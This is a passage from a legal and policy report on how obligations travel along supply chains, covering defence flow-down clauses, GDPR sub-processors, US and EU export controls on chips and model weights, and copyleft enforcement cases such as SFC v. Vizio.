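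The government could try to write such a claim into its contract clauses. Clause 252.204-7009, in the same deviation as 7012, covers contractors that help the department investigate cyber incidents and so see confidential information about the firms that were attacked. It makes the firm that reported the incident a third-party beneficiary, so that firm may sue the contractor for damages if the contractor misuses the information. Clause 7012 gives the government no equivalent right against lower-tier suppliers. The government might still argue that it was an intended beneficiary of a subcontract containing 7012, but it would have to persuade a court, and the argument fails if the subcontract omits the clause.

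### The Christian doctrine

American courts can repair an omission, but mainly at the top of the chain. Under the Christian doctrine, a court can treat a mandatory clause as part of a government contract even if it was left out. The doctrine is named after *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963). The government had cancelled a housing project at an army base, and the contract lacked the standard clause that lets the government end a contract for its own convenience. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains, the court applied the clause anyway, so the government did not have to pay the contractor's expected profits on the unbuilt houses.

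The doctrine exists so that officials cannot escape procurement policy by leaving out a clause, deliberately or by accident. Cohen Seglias' *Government Contracting Database*, another law firm's guide, quotes a 1993 Federal Circuit decision that rejected "automatic incorporation of every required contract clause". To be read into a contract, a required clause must also express a significant or deeply ingrained part of procurement policy. In *K-Con v. Secretary of the Army* (2018), the Federal Circuit found that clauses requiring construction contractors to provide bonds met this test, and read them into contracts for prefabricated buildings.

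Clause 7012 is a plausible candidate because contracting officers must include it in every defence contract except those solely for off-the-shelf items. But the government has required it for little more than a decade, so a contractor could argue that the policy is not deeply ingrained.

If a court did read clause 7012 into a prime contract, paragraph (m) would also apply, so the prime contractor would have had a duty to pass on a clause that was missing from its written contract. Its subcontractors, however, would still not have agreed to that clause.

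Courts have been reluctant to read the clause into the subcontract as well. Husch Blackwell's *Does The Christian Doctrine Apply To Subcontractors?*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that the doctrine is "almost certainly inapplicable to subcontractors". It relies on *Energy Labs v. Edwards Engineering* (2015), in which a subcontractor supplied heating and cooling equipment for the Chicago Transit Authority. The prime contractor had certified that the equipment would meet a federal buy-American requirement but had not passed that requirement on, and the court declined to read it into the subcontract. Construction Executive's *Does the Christian Doctrine Apply to Subcontractors?* (2020) explains that the doctrine protects the government, not contractors, so a prime contractor cannot use it to shift the cost of its own mistake to a supplier.

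*Energy Labs* is a single trial-court decision, and it concerned a city transit agency rather than a federal buyer. Another federal trial court had reached a different result in *UPMC Braddock v. Harris* (2013). Three Pittsburgh hospitals treated federal employees under agreements with a health plan that had a government contract. The court held that the hospitals were bound by federal equal-opportunity clauses missing from their agreements, because Labor Department regulations treated those clauses as part of every covered subcontract, whether or not anyone had written them in. An appeals court later vacated the decision because the dispute had become moot, so it is weak precedent. But it suggests that a government could close the gap by stating in a regulation that the duty applies even where a contractor has omitted the clause, which Clause 7012 does not do.

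### What European data protection does differently

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also relies on chains of contracts. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. A German retailer, for example, might send customer records to a call-centre company in India, which stores them with a hosting firm in the Philippines. The retailer is the controller, the call-centre company is its processor and the hosting firm is a sub-processor.

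Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to get the controller's authorisation before it hires a sub-processor, so the retailer should at least know that the hosting firm exists or have a chance to object to it. Under Article 28(4), the processor must then impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor by contract. If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the first processor remains "fully liable" to the controller.

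Under that last rule, the call-centre company is liable for the hosting firm's failure as well as its own. It cannot use the argument open to the Navy's prime contractor, that it chose its supplier carefully and copied every clause correctly. This gives it a reason to check suppliers, although the retailer's right is worth little if the call-centre company has no money.

Article 28(4) determines who must compensate the retailer, but a leak harms the retailer's customers. For transfers to countries whose data protection the EU has not recognised as adequate, companies can use standard contractual clauses, terms that the European Commission last replaced in 2021. The retailer and the call-centre company sign them, and the customers can enforce most of them as third-party beneficiaries. A customer in Munich can therefore sue the call-centre company even though she did not sign the contract.

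The parties must choose the law of an EU country that permits such claims. Irish law still has a privity rule, so Ireland made a regulation in 2021 to let individuals enforce the clauses.

When the call-centre company hires the hosting firm, their written contract must impose substantially the same duties on the hosting firm, including the customers' right to enforce them. The clauses also make the retailer liable to customers for damage that the call-centre company or its sub-processor causes by violating their rights. A customer can therefore bring her claim against a company in her own country instead of pursuing one in Manila.

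If the call-centre company leaves the terms out of its hosting contract, the customer can still claim against the call-centre company and the retailer, but has no contractual claim against the hosting firm. The standard clauses also require the call-centre company to include a term in the hosting contract that lets the retailer order the hosting firm to erase or return the data if the call-centre company collapses. The retailer has this right only if the call-centre company included the term before it collapsed.

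## Using statute: how re-export rules follow the item

If a firm leaves a flow-down clause out of a subcontract, the clause no longer binds firms further down the chain. American export law avoids this weakness by putting the duty on whoever moves a controlled item, whatever their contracts say. The main rules for civilian goods, including those with military uses, are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

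### Why the duty stays with the item

BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, covers all items of American origin "wherever located". It also covers some foreign-made items, either because they contain enough controlled American content or because they were made with American technology, software or equipment.

Suppose a Texas company sells a signal analyser, an instrument for testing radio and radar equipment, to a distributor in Germany. The distributor sells it to an engineering firm in Turkey, and a Russian company then offers to buy it from the Turkish firm. Shipping the analyser from Turkey to Russia would be a re-export, so the Turkish firm would need a BIS licence, just as the Texas company would. This requirement applies even though the Turkish firm has signed nothing and has never dealt with the Texas company.

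The Turkish firm's duty comes from regulation rather than a contract, so lack of privity does not protect it. Part 736 of the regulations contains ten general prohibitions, which begin "You may not" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). That wording covers anyone who handles the item. Exhaustion does not help the firm either, because the regulations impose this restriction, not the Texas company.

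The regulations also cover transfers that involve no shipment between countries. If the German distributor shows controlled technology or source code to a Brazilian employee, BIS generally treats this as a re-export to Brazil, with exceptions for some employees. A change of user or use within one country is an "in-country transfer", which can also require a licence. Sending goods through a third country does not avoid a licence requirement, because the regulations treat the shipment as going to its final destination.

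Many items subject to the EAR can be exported or re-exported without a licence, depending on the type of item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS classifies sensitive items on its Commerce Control List. Everything else under the regulations is "EAR99", which mostly needs a licence only for embargoed countries, blacklisted buyers or prohibited uses.

### Notice, and the ban on dealing in tainted goods

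A reseller in Turkey may know nothing of American regulations, so BIS requires the original exporter to give notice. BIS's *§ 758.6 Destination control statement and other information furnished to consignees* usually requires exporters of goods on the Commerce Control List to print a set statement on the commercial invoice. The statement says that the US government controls the goods and has authorised them only for the country and user named. The buyer may not pass them on, even "after being incorporated into other items", unless the US government approves or American law otherwise allows it.

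The duty applies with or without the statement, so if the German distributor leaves the statement off its own invoice, the Turkish firm is still bound but is less likely to know it. Section 758.6 requires the exporter to give this notice only for physical shipments, so a software download does not need the statement.

BIS's *Part 764* also forbids people to buy, store, use, sell, finance or service an item that is subject to the EAR if they know that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. If the Turkish firm ships the analyser to Russia without a licence, a technician in Dubai who knows this may not repair it, and a bank that knows may not finance its resale. "Knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so deliberately not asking is no defence.

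Later recipients keep their GPL licences even if a distributor breaches the GPL, but a breach of the export rules restricts everyone who later learns of it. Even someone who bought the analyser in good faith would have to stop using it after learning of the breach, unless BIS gave permission.

### The de minimis calculation

A foreign manufacturer that uses American parts needs to know whether its own product is subject to the EAR. Under the de minimis rule, the product usually escapes if controlled American content makes up a small enough share of its value:

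controlled US content ÷ price of the finished product × 100 = percentage of US content

Suppose a South Korean company sells a server for $100,000, and the server contains $22,000 of controlled American content, or 22 percent. The limit is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for countries in the strictest groups, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The server is therefore subject to the EAR if the company sends it to Iran, but not if the company sends it to Mexico. A product exactly at the limit counts as within it.

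A price change alone can affect the result. If the company cuts the price to $80,000, the same parts make up 27.5 percent of the value and the server becomes subject to the EAR for every destination. With $22,000 of controlled content, the server must be priced at $88,000 or more to stay within the 25 percent limit.

American content counts as controlled only if it would need a licence to go to the destination by itself, so the $22,000 may also change from country to country. Suppose the server contains another $15,000 of ordinary American fans and power supplies. They do not count for Mexico, because they need no licence to go there. But BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* count even EAR99 parts for certain sanctioned countries, so the controlled share for one of those could rise to 37 percent.

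The manufacturer calculates the percentage itself and must keep a record of its method. It must use fair market prices, so it cannot reduce the percentage by buying parts cheaply from an affiliated American supplier. If the product is technology rather than goods or software, the manufacturer must also send BIS a report and wait 30 days before relying on the rule.

For some items there is no minimum, and any amount of the relevant American content is enough. They include

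- encryption technology that incorporates controlled American encryption technology;
- computers above a set performance level that contain certain American chips, for some destinations;
- goods containing listed American military or satellite parts, for countries under a US arms embargo, including China;
- some chipmaking machines that contain an American integrated circuit, for many of the same countries;
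- foreign technology that draws on certain American jet-engine technology.

The South Korean server could be on this list, so its manufacturer must check the performance level before relying on the 22 percent figure.

### The foreign direct product rule

The de minimis calculation ignores American technology used to design or manufacture a product, so a chip made entirely on American machines may have no American content. The foreign direct product rule covers such goods. It is a family of rules, each of which combines a type of American input with a type of product and a destination, user or use. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out these combinations in a table.

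Suppose a Singaporean company designs a powerful AI chip, and a factory in Taiwan manufactures it. The rule for advanced computing applies as follows.

1. *Classify the chip.* The rule covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. A simple controller for a washing machine would fall outside it.
2. *Trace how it was made.* The chip qualifies if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software. It also qualifies if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. One essential testing machine may be enough, even if another company built that machine outside the United States from American technology.
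3. *Check the destination.* This rule applies to chips going anywhere in the world, so a chip that passes the first two steps is subject to the EAR. Some of the other rules apply only to particular countries or buyers.
4. *Decide whether the shipment needs a licence.* A shipment to China does. One to a German company generally does not, unless that company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

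Since 19 November 2026, the factory would normally need a licence even to send the chips back to the company that designed them. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect that day, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high there. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

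Other versions of the rule depend on the buyer and can cover much less advanced chips. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations it considers a security risk. A foreign-made chip can become subject to the EAR because certain listed companies, such as the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, are buying it or will use it in their products.

A distributor cannot tell from a finished chip which machines made it. Any firm in the supply chain can give the next a certificate, based on a BIS model, stating that an item would be subject to the EAR in specified circumstances. The certificate is optional, and a firm that receives one must still make its own checks. For many advanced chips, BIS requires manufacturers and packaging companies to presume that the strictest AI controls apply unless they can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU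 Remote Access* (2026), the November rule left fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

### Published information and downloadable weights

Once unclassified technology or software is published, it is no longer subject to the EAR, so anyone may send it to another country without a BIS licence. Under section 734.7, material is published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough.

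Section 734.7 therefore generally takes a model's weights outside the re-export rules if the developer posts them for anyone to download. A firm in Turkey that downloads the weights and sends them to Russia has not re-exported a controlled item, although separate sanctions may restrict its dealings with the recipient. The statutory method that works best for binding distant recipients of a machine is mostly unavailable for open-weight models.

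The exclusion applies less clearly to a model released under a use-restricted licence. A ban on covert surveillance does not limit who may receive the weights, but a duty to attach the same terms to every copy does restrict how they are disseminated. Section 734.7 does not settle whether that restriction is enough to lose the exclusion. A developer that approves each recipient, or forbids recipients to pass the weights on, would have a much weaker claim to have published them.

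Losing the exclusion would not help the developer enforce its surveillance ban. BIS would control the model according to its own lists of items, countries, buyers and uses, and a private investigator secretly filming employees in Ohio would probably not break any of those rules.

BIS can narrow the exclusion. Files that let a computer-controlled machine make a firearm frame or receiver remain subject to the EAR even when someone posts them online, and so does some published encryption software. BIS could try to add model weights, but it would probably face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. It would also have no practical way to recall copies people have already downloaded.

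### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS placed some model weights under export control. The AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers had not published the weights. The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless they were less powerful than the best open-weight model. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could avoid the licence requirement under set conditions.

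The rule also included a foreign direct product rule for weights. If a French laboratory had trained a closed model above the threshold on advanced chips subject to the EAR, the model's weights would have been subject to the EAR too, wherever the laboratory sent them. The rule expressly covered foreign-produced weights that someone had fine-tuned or quantized (compressed by storing the numbers less precisely), so a later recipient could not escape the controls simply by modifying the model.

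BIS never enforced any of this. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. But Part 734 of the regulations still contained the rule for weights in August 2026. The interim rule of November 2026 formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster report that this removed classification 4E091.

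As of early December 2026, the EAR have no classification specifically for model weights. Unpublished American weights are probably still subject to the general rules, which could require a licence to send them to an embargoed country, a listed company or a weapons project. A developer would not need a licence for most other transfers.

The November rule focuses on the chips that run models. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get round limits on physical shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it handles. About 760 Nvidia H100 chips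 would reach it.

The control also applies if the use changes after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and two years later starts renting most of them to a Chinese AI company. The data centre then needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Morrison Foerster note that this applies whether or not the firm now holding the chips took part in the original sale, and that the de minimis rule provides no exemption.

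BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

### Companies owned by listed companies

A company on the Entity List might avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS tried to prevent this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the rule extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties, separately or together, own at least 50 percent. BIS modelled it on the Treasury's long-standing rule for financial sanctions.

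The rule is not currently in force. BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, warned that the rule would return automatically unless BIS acted again. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. China extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

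A regulator can impose or suspend a duty like this for everyone at once by publishing a notice, whereas firms must change a flow-down clause one contract at a time. But a distributor's duties may depend on the latest trade talks as a result, and the distributor may have to investigate who owns its customers to prepare for a rule that could return in January.

### Europe's hybrid: a statute that requires a contract

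The European Union generally does not claim that its sanctions bind foreign companies with no European connection, even when those companies hold goods exported from the EU. Its main regulation on trade with Russia, Regulation 833/2014, applies to people and companies in the EU, to EU nationals and EU companies elsewhere, and to business done at least partly in the EU. To reach buyers outside those groups, the EU added Article 12g in December 2023. The article requires exporters of certain sensitive goods to include a term in their contracts with foreign buyers that forbids re-export to Russia or for use in Russia.

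The duty applies to items such as aviation goods, firearms and the electronic components that Russia most needs for weapons. Sales to listed partner countries, including the United States and Japan, are exempt. The contract must contain "adequate remedies" for a breach, and an exporter that learns of a breach must tell its national authority. Article 12ga requires similar terms when a European company licenses intellectual property connected with the most sensitive items.

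If a Dutch company sells navigation components to a distributor in Kazakhstan, Article 12g obliges the Dutch company to include the re-export ban in the contract. The distributor's duty comes only from that contract. If the distributor sells the components to Russia, the Dutch company can end the contract or claim whatever penalty the parties agreed. If the Dutch company leaves the ban out, it has broken EU law, but the distributor has not agreed to the ban.

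The same problem arises at the next sale. Article 12g does not itself require the distributor to put the ban in its own sales contracts. The European Commission's model clause does have the buyer promise its best efforts to stop resellers from defeating the ban. But a second Kazakh firm that buys the components without any such term has no contractual duty to the Dutch company. Under the American rules, that firm would need a licence to re-export comparable American components to Russia, even if nobody had told it.

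Under Article 12g, the first exporter faces a public penalty for omitting the ban from its contract, so it has a reason to include the ban even when it would rather not upset a customer. This addresses one cause of leakage in a chain of contracts.

### Foreign objections and the American reply

Other governments have long disputed whether the United States may regulate goods in this way. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign firms making equipment with American technology. It wanted to delay a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their origin therefore gave the United States no authority over the people who held them abroad.

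The Community also objected to contracts that imposed the same control. Many European licensees had promised their American suppliers to obey US export law. The Community argued that a government that systematically encouraged such promises was using private contracts to escape the limits international law places on its jurisdiction.

European governments and courts acted on these objections. France ordered the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver compressors for the pipeline. Separately, a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, to deliver seismic sensors destined for the Soviet Union. The court found no basis in international law for applying the American ban to a Dutch company's sale of goods that did not come from the United States. The Reagan administration lifted the pipeline controls that November.

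The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, though it does not list the EAR as a whole. The dispute has since spread beyond Europe, and China adopted its own blocking rules in 2021. In October 2025 China also announced controls similar to those it had criticised, covering some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. It suspended them a month later.

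The US government's basic answer is that it sets terms for access to American technology, and foreign companies that dislike them can buy elsewhere. This argument is most persuasive for goods that left the United States with a notice on the invoice. It is weaker for a chip with no American parts, made in Taiwan on a machine assembled in Malaysia, particularly if no factory could make an equivalent chip without American equipment.

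Under section 734.12, complying with either the EAR or a foreign law does not excuse a breach of the other. A company can therefore face penalties from one government for doing what another requires. Many choose to follow the US rules, because BIS can cut them off from American goods. In the November 2026 rule, BIS also puts pressure on governments by warning that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

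The United States has sometimes relaxed its re-export rules for allies that impose their own controls. One of the no-minimum rules, for a type of machine used to make advanced chips, does not apply if the country that first exported the machine has it on its own control list. BIS notes in a footnote that Japan added such equipment to its list in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

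## Detecting and stopping copyleft violations

Programmers, customers and a few nonprofits have to detect copyleft violations themselves, because no government agency polices these licences the way the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) polices re-exports. Usually only a copyright holder can sue the violator.

### Finding a violation

The simplest check is to ask for the source code. An owner of the home security camera described earlier can request it under the manufacturer's written offer and try to compile it. If the manufacturer has left out a file or a build script, the code won't compile or will produce a different program from the one in the camera. Getting the complete code can take years. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* reports six failed submissions of source code in a dispute over a television bought in 2018.

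A manufacturer that ignores the GPL may not offer the source code, so an investigator has to examine the software in the product. The investigator can often download the firmware, the software stored in the device, as an update from the manufacturer's website. If not, a technician can sometimes copy it from the memory chip. Unpacking tools then split the firmware into separate files. Compiling a program removes the programmers' comments but keeps the messages it shows to users, which often identify it. For example, BusyBox, a GPL-licensed set of basic commands found in many small Linux devices, prints its name and version number.

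Hemel, Kalleberg and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Software License Violations Through Binary Code Clone Detection*, automated the search for such text and proposed two methods that do not need it. One compresses the suspect file together with a known program. Compression stores repeated material only once, so if the pair shrinks much more than the files do separately, they probably share code. The other measures how short a list of changes would turn one file into the other.

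Companies run similar scanners on source code before they release a product or buy another firm. The scanner compares each file with a database of open-source projects and reports the licences of any matches. A match shows that the code is present, but the company may still be complying with its licence. Scanning also requires a copy of the program, which outsiders lack if an operator runs it only on its own servers. They may therefore learn of an Affero GPL violation there only from an employee or a revealing error message.

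### Injunctions and settlements

Harald Welte won the first court orders enforcing the GPL. He was a Berlin programmer who helped lead work on netfilter, the firewall code in the Linux kernel. In April 2004 a Munich court granted him a preliminary injunction against the German subsidiary of Sitecom, which was selling wireless routers that contained netfilter without the licence text or the source. The court confirmed the order in May after hearing Sitecom's objections. Sitecom could keep selling the routers only if it complied with the GPL.

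German courts can issue such orders within days and without proof of financial loss, but the copyright holder must apply soon after discovering the infringement. D-Link, another router maker, argued that the GPL was not binding, but a Frankfurt court rejected this in 2006 and ordered the company to repay what Welte had spent on buying and examining its device, along with legal costs. By June 2006 Welte's project, gpl-violations.org, had counted 100 completed cases, few of which needed a judgment. The president of the Free Software Foundation Europe credits this work with making OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, possible (Rijo, 2026, *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award*).

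The speed of German injunctions also attracted Patrick McHardy, another netfilter developer, who got companies to promise a penalty for any future breach, then looked for further breaches and demanded payment. The netfilter project suspended him in 2016. The following year, many kernel developers committed to giving violators the cure periods in version 3 of the GPL, although the kernel is licensed under version 2.

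American enforcement began in September 2007, when two BusyBox developers sued Monsoon Multimedia, which sold devices for watching television over the internet. Monsoon settled within weeks, agreeing to publish the source code, appoint an officer responsible for open-source compliance, try to notify earlier customers of their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. Several other companies settled on similar terms.

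In December 2009 Erik Andersen, one of the developers of BusyBox, and Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, sued 14 companies. One of them, the television maker Westinghouse Digital Electronics, stopped defending the case. A New York court banned it from distributing BusyBox and ordered it to hand over its remaining infringing televisions. The court also awarded $90,000 in damages, three times the basic amount because the infringement was wilful, plus about $47,000 in costs. The judgment shows what remedies an author can obtain, but it did little to test the GPL because Westinghouse had stopped contesting the case.

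A settlement can also suspend a violator's right to use the code. Stockfish is a chess program licensed under version 3 of the GPL. Its developers accused the German company ChessBase of selling programs derived from it, including Fat Fritz 2, without properly disclosing their origin or supplying the full source. In 2021 they declared ChessBase's licence terminated and sued in Munich. In a November 2022 settlement, ChessBase agreed to appoint a compliance officer and to stop distributing products containing Stockfish code for a year, after which it could use the code again under the GPL.

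### Proving who wrote the code

Christoph Hellwig, a long-standing Linux kernel developer, sued VMware in Hamburg in 2015 with funding from Software Freedom Conservancy. VMware sold ESXi, a system for running several virtual computers on one machine. Hellwig argued that ESXi combined Linux code, some of it his, with VMware's own core program, and that VMware therefore had to release the source code of the combined work.

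The court dismissed Christoph Hellwig's claim against VMware in 2016 because he had not shown which protected parts of ESXi were his. He had pointed to the Linux kernel's public change history, which records who submitted each change. But many people had revised the same files, and the judges expected him to identify his own contributions, explain why copyright protected them and show that they were in VMware's product. An appeal court rejected his case in 2019, again for lack of proof.

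Neither court decided whether ESXi was a derivative of Linux, the question that made the case important. VMware later removed the disputed component but did not have to release its core program. Large open-source projects have many potential claimants, each of whom may own only scattered lines of code. An author who expects to enforce a licence can reduce this problem by keeping clear records of authorship or by collecting contributors' copyrights in one organisation, as the Free Software Foundation has long done for some of its programs.

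### Claims for money

Damages are easier to calculate when the author also sells the software under a commercial licence. Artifex does this with Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files and other documents. Customers can use it for free under the copyleft terms or pay for a commercial licence. Artifex accused Hancom, a South Korean maker of office software, of including Ghostscript in its products without following the copyleft terms or paying.

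Artifex sued Hancom in California for copyright infringement and breach of contract. In April 2017 the federal trial court refused to dismiss the contract claim. Hancom had not signed anything, but Artifex alleged that Hancom had used Ghostscript and said publicly that its use was licensed under the GPL, which was enough to plead that a contract existed. In September the court ruled that a jury could measure Artifex's loss by the price of the commercial licence. The parties settled that year on undisclosed terms, before a jury had set damages.

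A French case did produce an award. Entr'Ouvert, a cooperative, publishes Lasso, a library that lets people use one login for several websites, under the GPL and sells a commercial licence to companies that want different terms. Orange used Lasso in an identity system it supplied for a French government portal, and Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011. A Paris court held in 2019 that a licensee's breach was a matter for contract law, so Entr'Ouvert could not sue for copyright infringement, and an appeal court agreed. France's highest civil court overturned the appeal court's decision in 2022.

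In February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal found that Orange had infringed Entr'Ouvert's copyright. It awarded €800,000 before costs: €500,000 for lost earnings, €150,000 for Orange's profits and €150,000 for moral harm. An author who never sells exceptions to the GPL would find it harder to show lost earnings. The 13-year wait for compensation would have ruined many small claimants.

### Can a customer sue?

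Customers often want the source code more than its authors want to sue for it. *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* will test whether an American customer can enforce the GPL. Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it ran on Linux. *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (Kühn, 2026) says that Vizio failed to provide the complete source, the scripts for compiling and installing it, and the files needed to relink the LGPL libraries. The nonprofit sued in a California state court in October 2021 as a buyer claiming breach of contract, and it wants the code rather than damages.

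Software Freedom Conservancy's main argument is that Vizio made a contract with the Linux developers by distributing their work under the GPL, and that buyers are third-party beneficiaries of that contract. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court set three requirements for such a claim. The third party must stand to benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the contracting parties, and letting the third party sue must fit the contract's objectives and the contracting parties' reasonable expectations.

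Buyers clearly benefit from receiving source code, and version 2 supports the second requirement by requiring distributors to offer the source to "any third party". The parties' expectations are more doubtful. Vizio cited the Free Software Foundation's published answer that copyright holders have the power to enforce the GPL, and a similar earlier statement by Kühn. The Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2023) held that the Foundation's answer was inadmissible hearsay and would not have bound the court anyway. If Vizio gets such statements admitted at trial, they could still help show what authors who used the GPL expected.

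#### The copyright defence

Vizio also argued that a customer could have no contract claim at all. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that merely duplicate a copyright owner's exclusive rights. Vizio relied on the reasoning of *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which had strengthened authors' position. It argued that if supplying the source code is a condition of the licence, failing to supply it is copyright infringement, for which only the copyright owner can sue.

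LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* reports that in May 2022 a federal judge rejected Vizio's argument that the claim belonged under copyright law, and returned the case to state court. The judge thought a right to receive source code was "the very opposite" of copyright's right to stop people copying. The state judge, Sandy Leal, was not bound by that ruling but also refused to dismiss the claim, in December 2023. The same sentence of the GPL may therefore be enforceable both by authors, as a copyright condition, and by customers, as a contractual promise.

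#### Reinstalling modified software

Vizio won a narrower point in December 2025. In the Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Leal held that version 2's duty to supply installation scripts required Vizio to release code that people could change and use elsewhere, but not to supply what they would need to reinstall modified software on a television and keep the television working properly. She reasoned that the drafters could easily have written such a requirement if they had wanted one.

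Software Freedom Conservancy replied the next day, in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), that it had never asked for this. The nonprofit accepts that Vizio's own television app may stop working after a customer installs a modified Linux system, but it wants the means to install that system.

This reply does not fully match the plaintiff's earlier answer to Vizio in the case, which asked for files that would let a person of ordinary skill install the software on the same device with "all features of the original program" retained. The Orange County Superior Court read that answer as raising the question Vizio had posed. But "the original program" could mean the Linux software alone, without Vizio's app. The order does not clearly decide whether Vizio must supply scripts that install a modified Linux system on a television if the television then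 loses its other functions.

#### What is left for trial

Software Freedom Conservancy also argues that it has a direct contract with Vizio, a claim that does not depend on third-party beneficiaries. It says that a menu on the television offered the source code on request, and that one of its employees accepted the offer through customer support. In a court filing, Vizio (2025) objected that the nonprofit had never alleged such a contract until just before trial. Leal was at first inclined to accept the direct-contract argument, as Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reported on 4 December.

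She did not keep to it, and her February 2026 order sent both arguments to trial, according to *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, an account by the law firm Baker Botts. The parties disputed who had requested the code and when, as well as the evidence on whether the GPL was meant to benefit buyers.

The trial was due to begin on 12 January 2026, but the court gave priority to an older case and moved the trial to 10 August. It seems not to have started then either, since Software Freedom Conservancy has more recently listed it for "late 2026" and Rijo still treated the lawsuit as ongoing on 13 November. There appears to have been no verdict by early December.

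A victory over Vizio would not bind other courts. Baker Botts point out that the nonprofit may also struggle to prove a financial loss, though the court could order Vizio to hand over the code. If other courts followed the decision, anyone who bought a device containing copyleft code could enforce the licence. They would need a receipt rather than proof that they wrote particular lines of code, the requirement that defeated Hellwig.

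### How common violations are

Lawsuits are a poor measure of how often companies break copyleft terms, because most violations never reach court. Larger samples exist, but each measures something slightly different.

Black Duck, a company that sells software audits, examined 965 commercial codebases for its 2025 *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* report. It found licence conflicts in 56 percent of them, meaning that a component's licence appeared incompatible with another licence or with the way the company used the code. Many of these audits take place during acquisitions, so the sample overrepresents firms that are up for sale. The auditors also see code that a company has not yet distributed, so they may count conflicts that the company fixes before any duty arises.

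A figure for whole codebases also makes conflicts look more common than they are among individual components. Suppose a codebase contains 900 open-source components, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a conflict. The chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 59 percent. More than half of such codebases could therefore have a conflict even if companies handled 99.9 percent of components correctly.

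The measured rate is lower in package registries, the public collections from which programmers download components. *Understanding and Remediating Open-Source License Incompatibilities in the PyPI Ecosystem* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) found incompatible licences in 7.27 percent of package releases in the main registry for Python. In 61.3 percent of those cases, the conflict came from an indirect dependency, a component required by another component, which the package's author may never have looked at. The sample leaves out proprietary products, where companies have the strongest reason to withhold source code. The study also relies on the licences that packages declare, and counts an obscure package as heavily as one with millions of users.

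In *Identifying Open-Source License Violation and 1-day Security Risk at Large Scale*, Duan, Bijlani and colleagues (2017) scanned 1.6 million free Android apps and found more than 40,000 potential violations of the GPL or Affero GPL, about 2.5 percent of the total. The count probably misses some violations, because the scanner could recognise only the libraries in its database and the sample contained no paid apps. It may also wrongly include apps whose developers supplied the source to users who asked.

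None of these studies fully measures leakage, because none follows a program from one recipient to the next. They suggest that many conflicts arise because nobody checked a component's licence. Scanning before release can prevent these conflicts, but it won't stop a manufacturer that knowingly ignores its duties.

### Code reproduced by AI tools

A programmer who copies a file from an open-source project can usually see its licence notice, but an AI coding tool may supply the same code without the notice, and the programmer may not realise that it is a copy.

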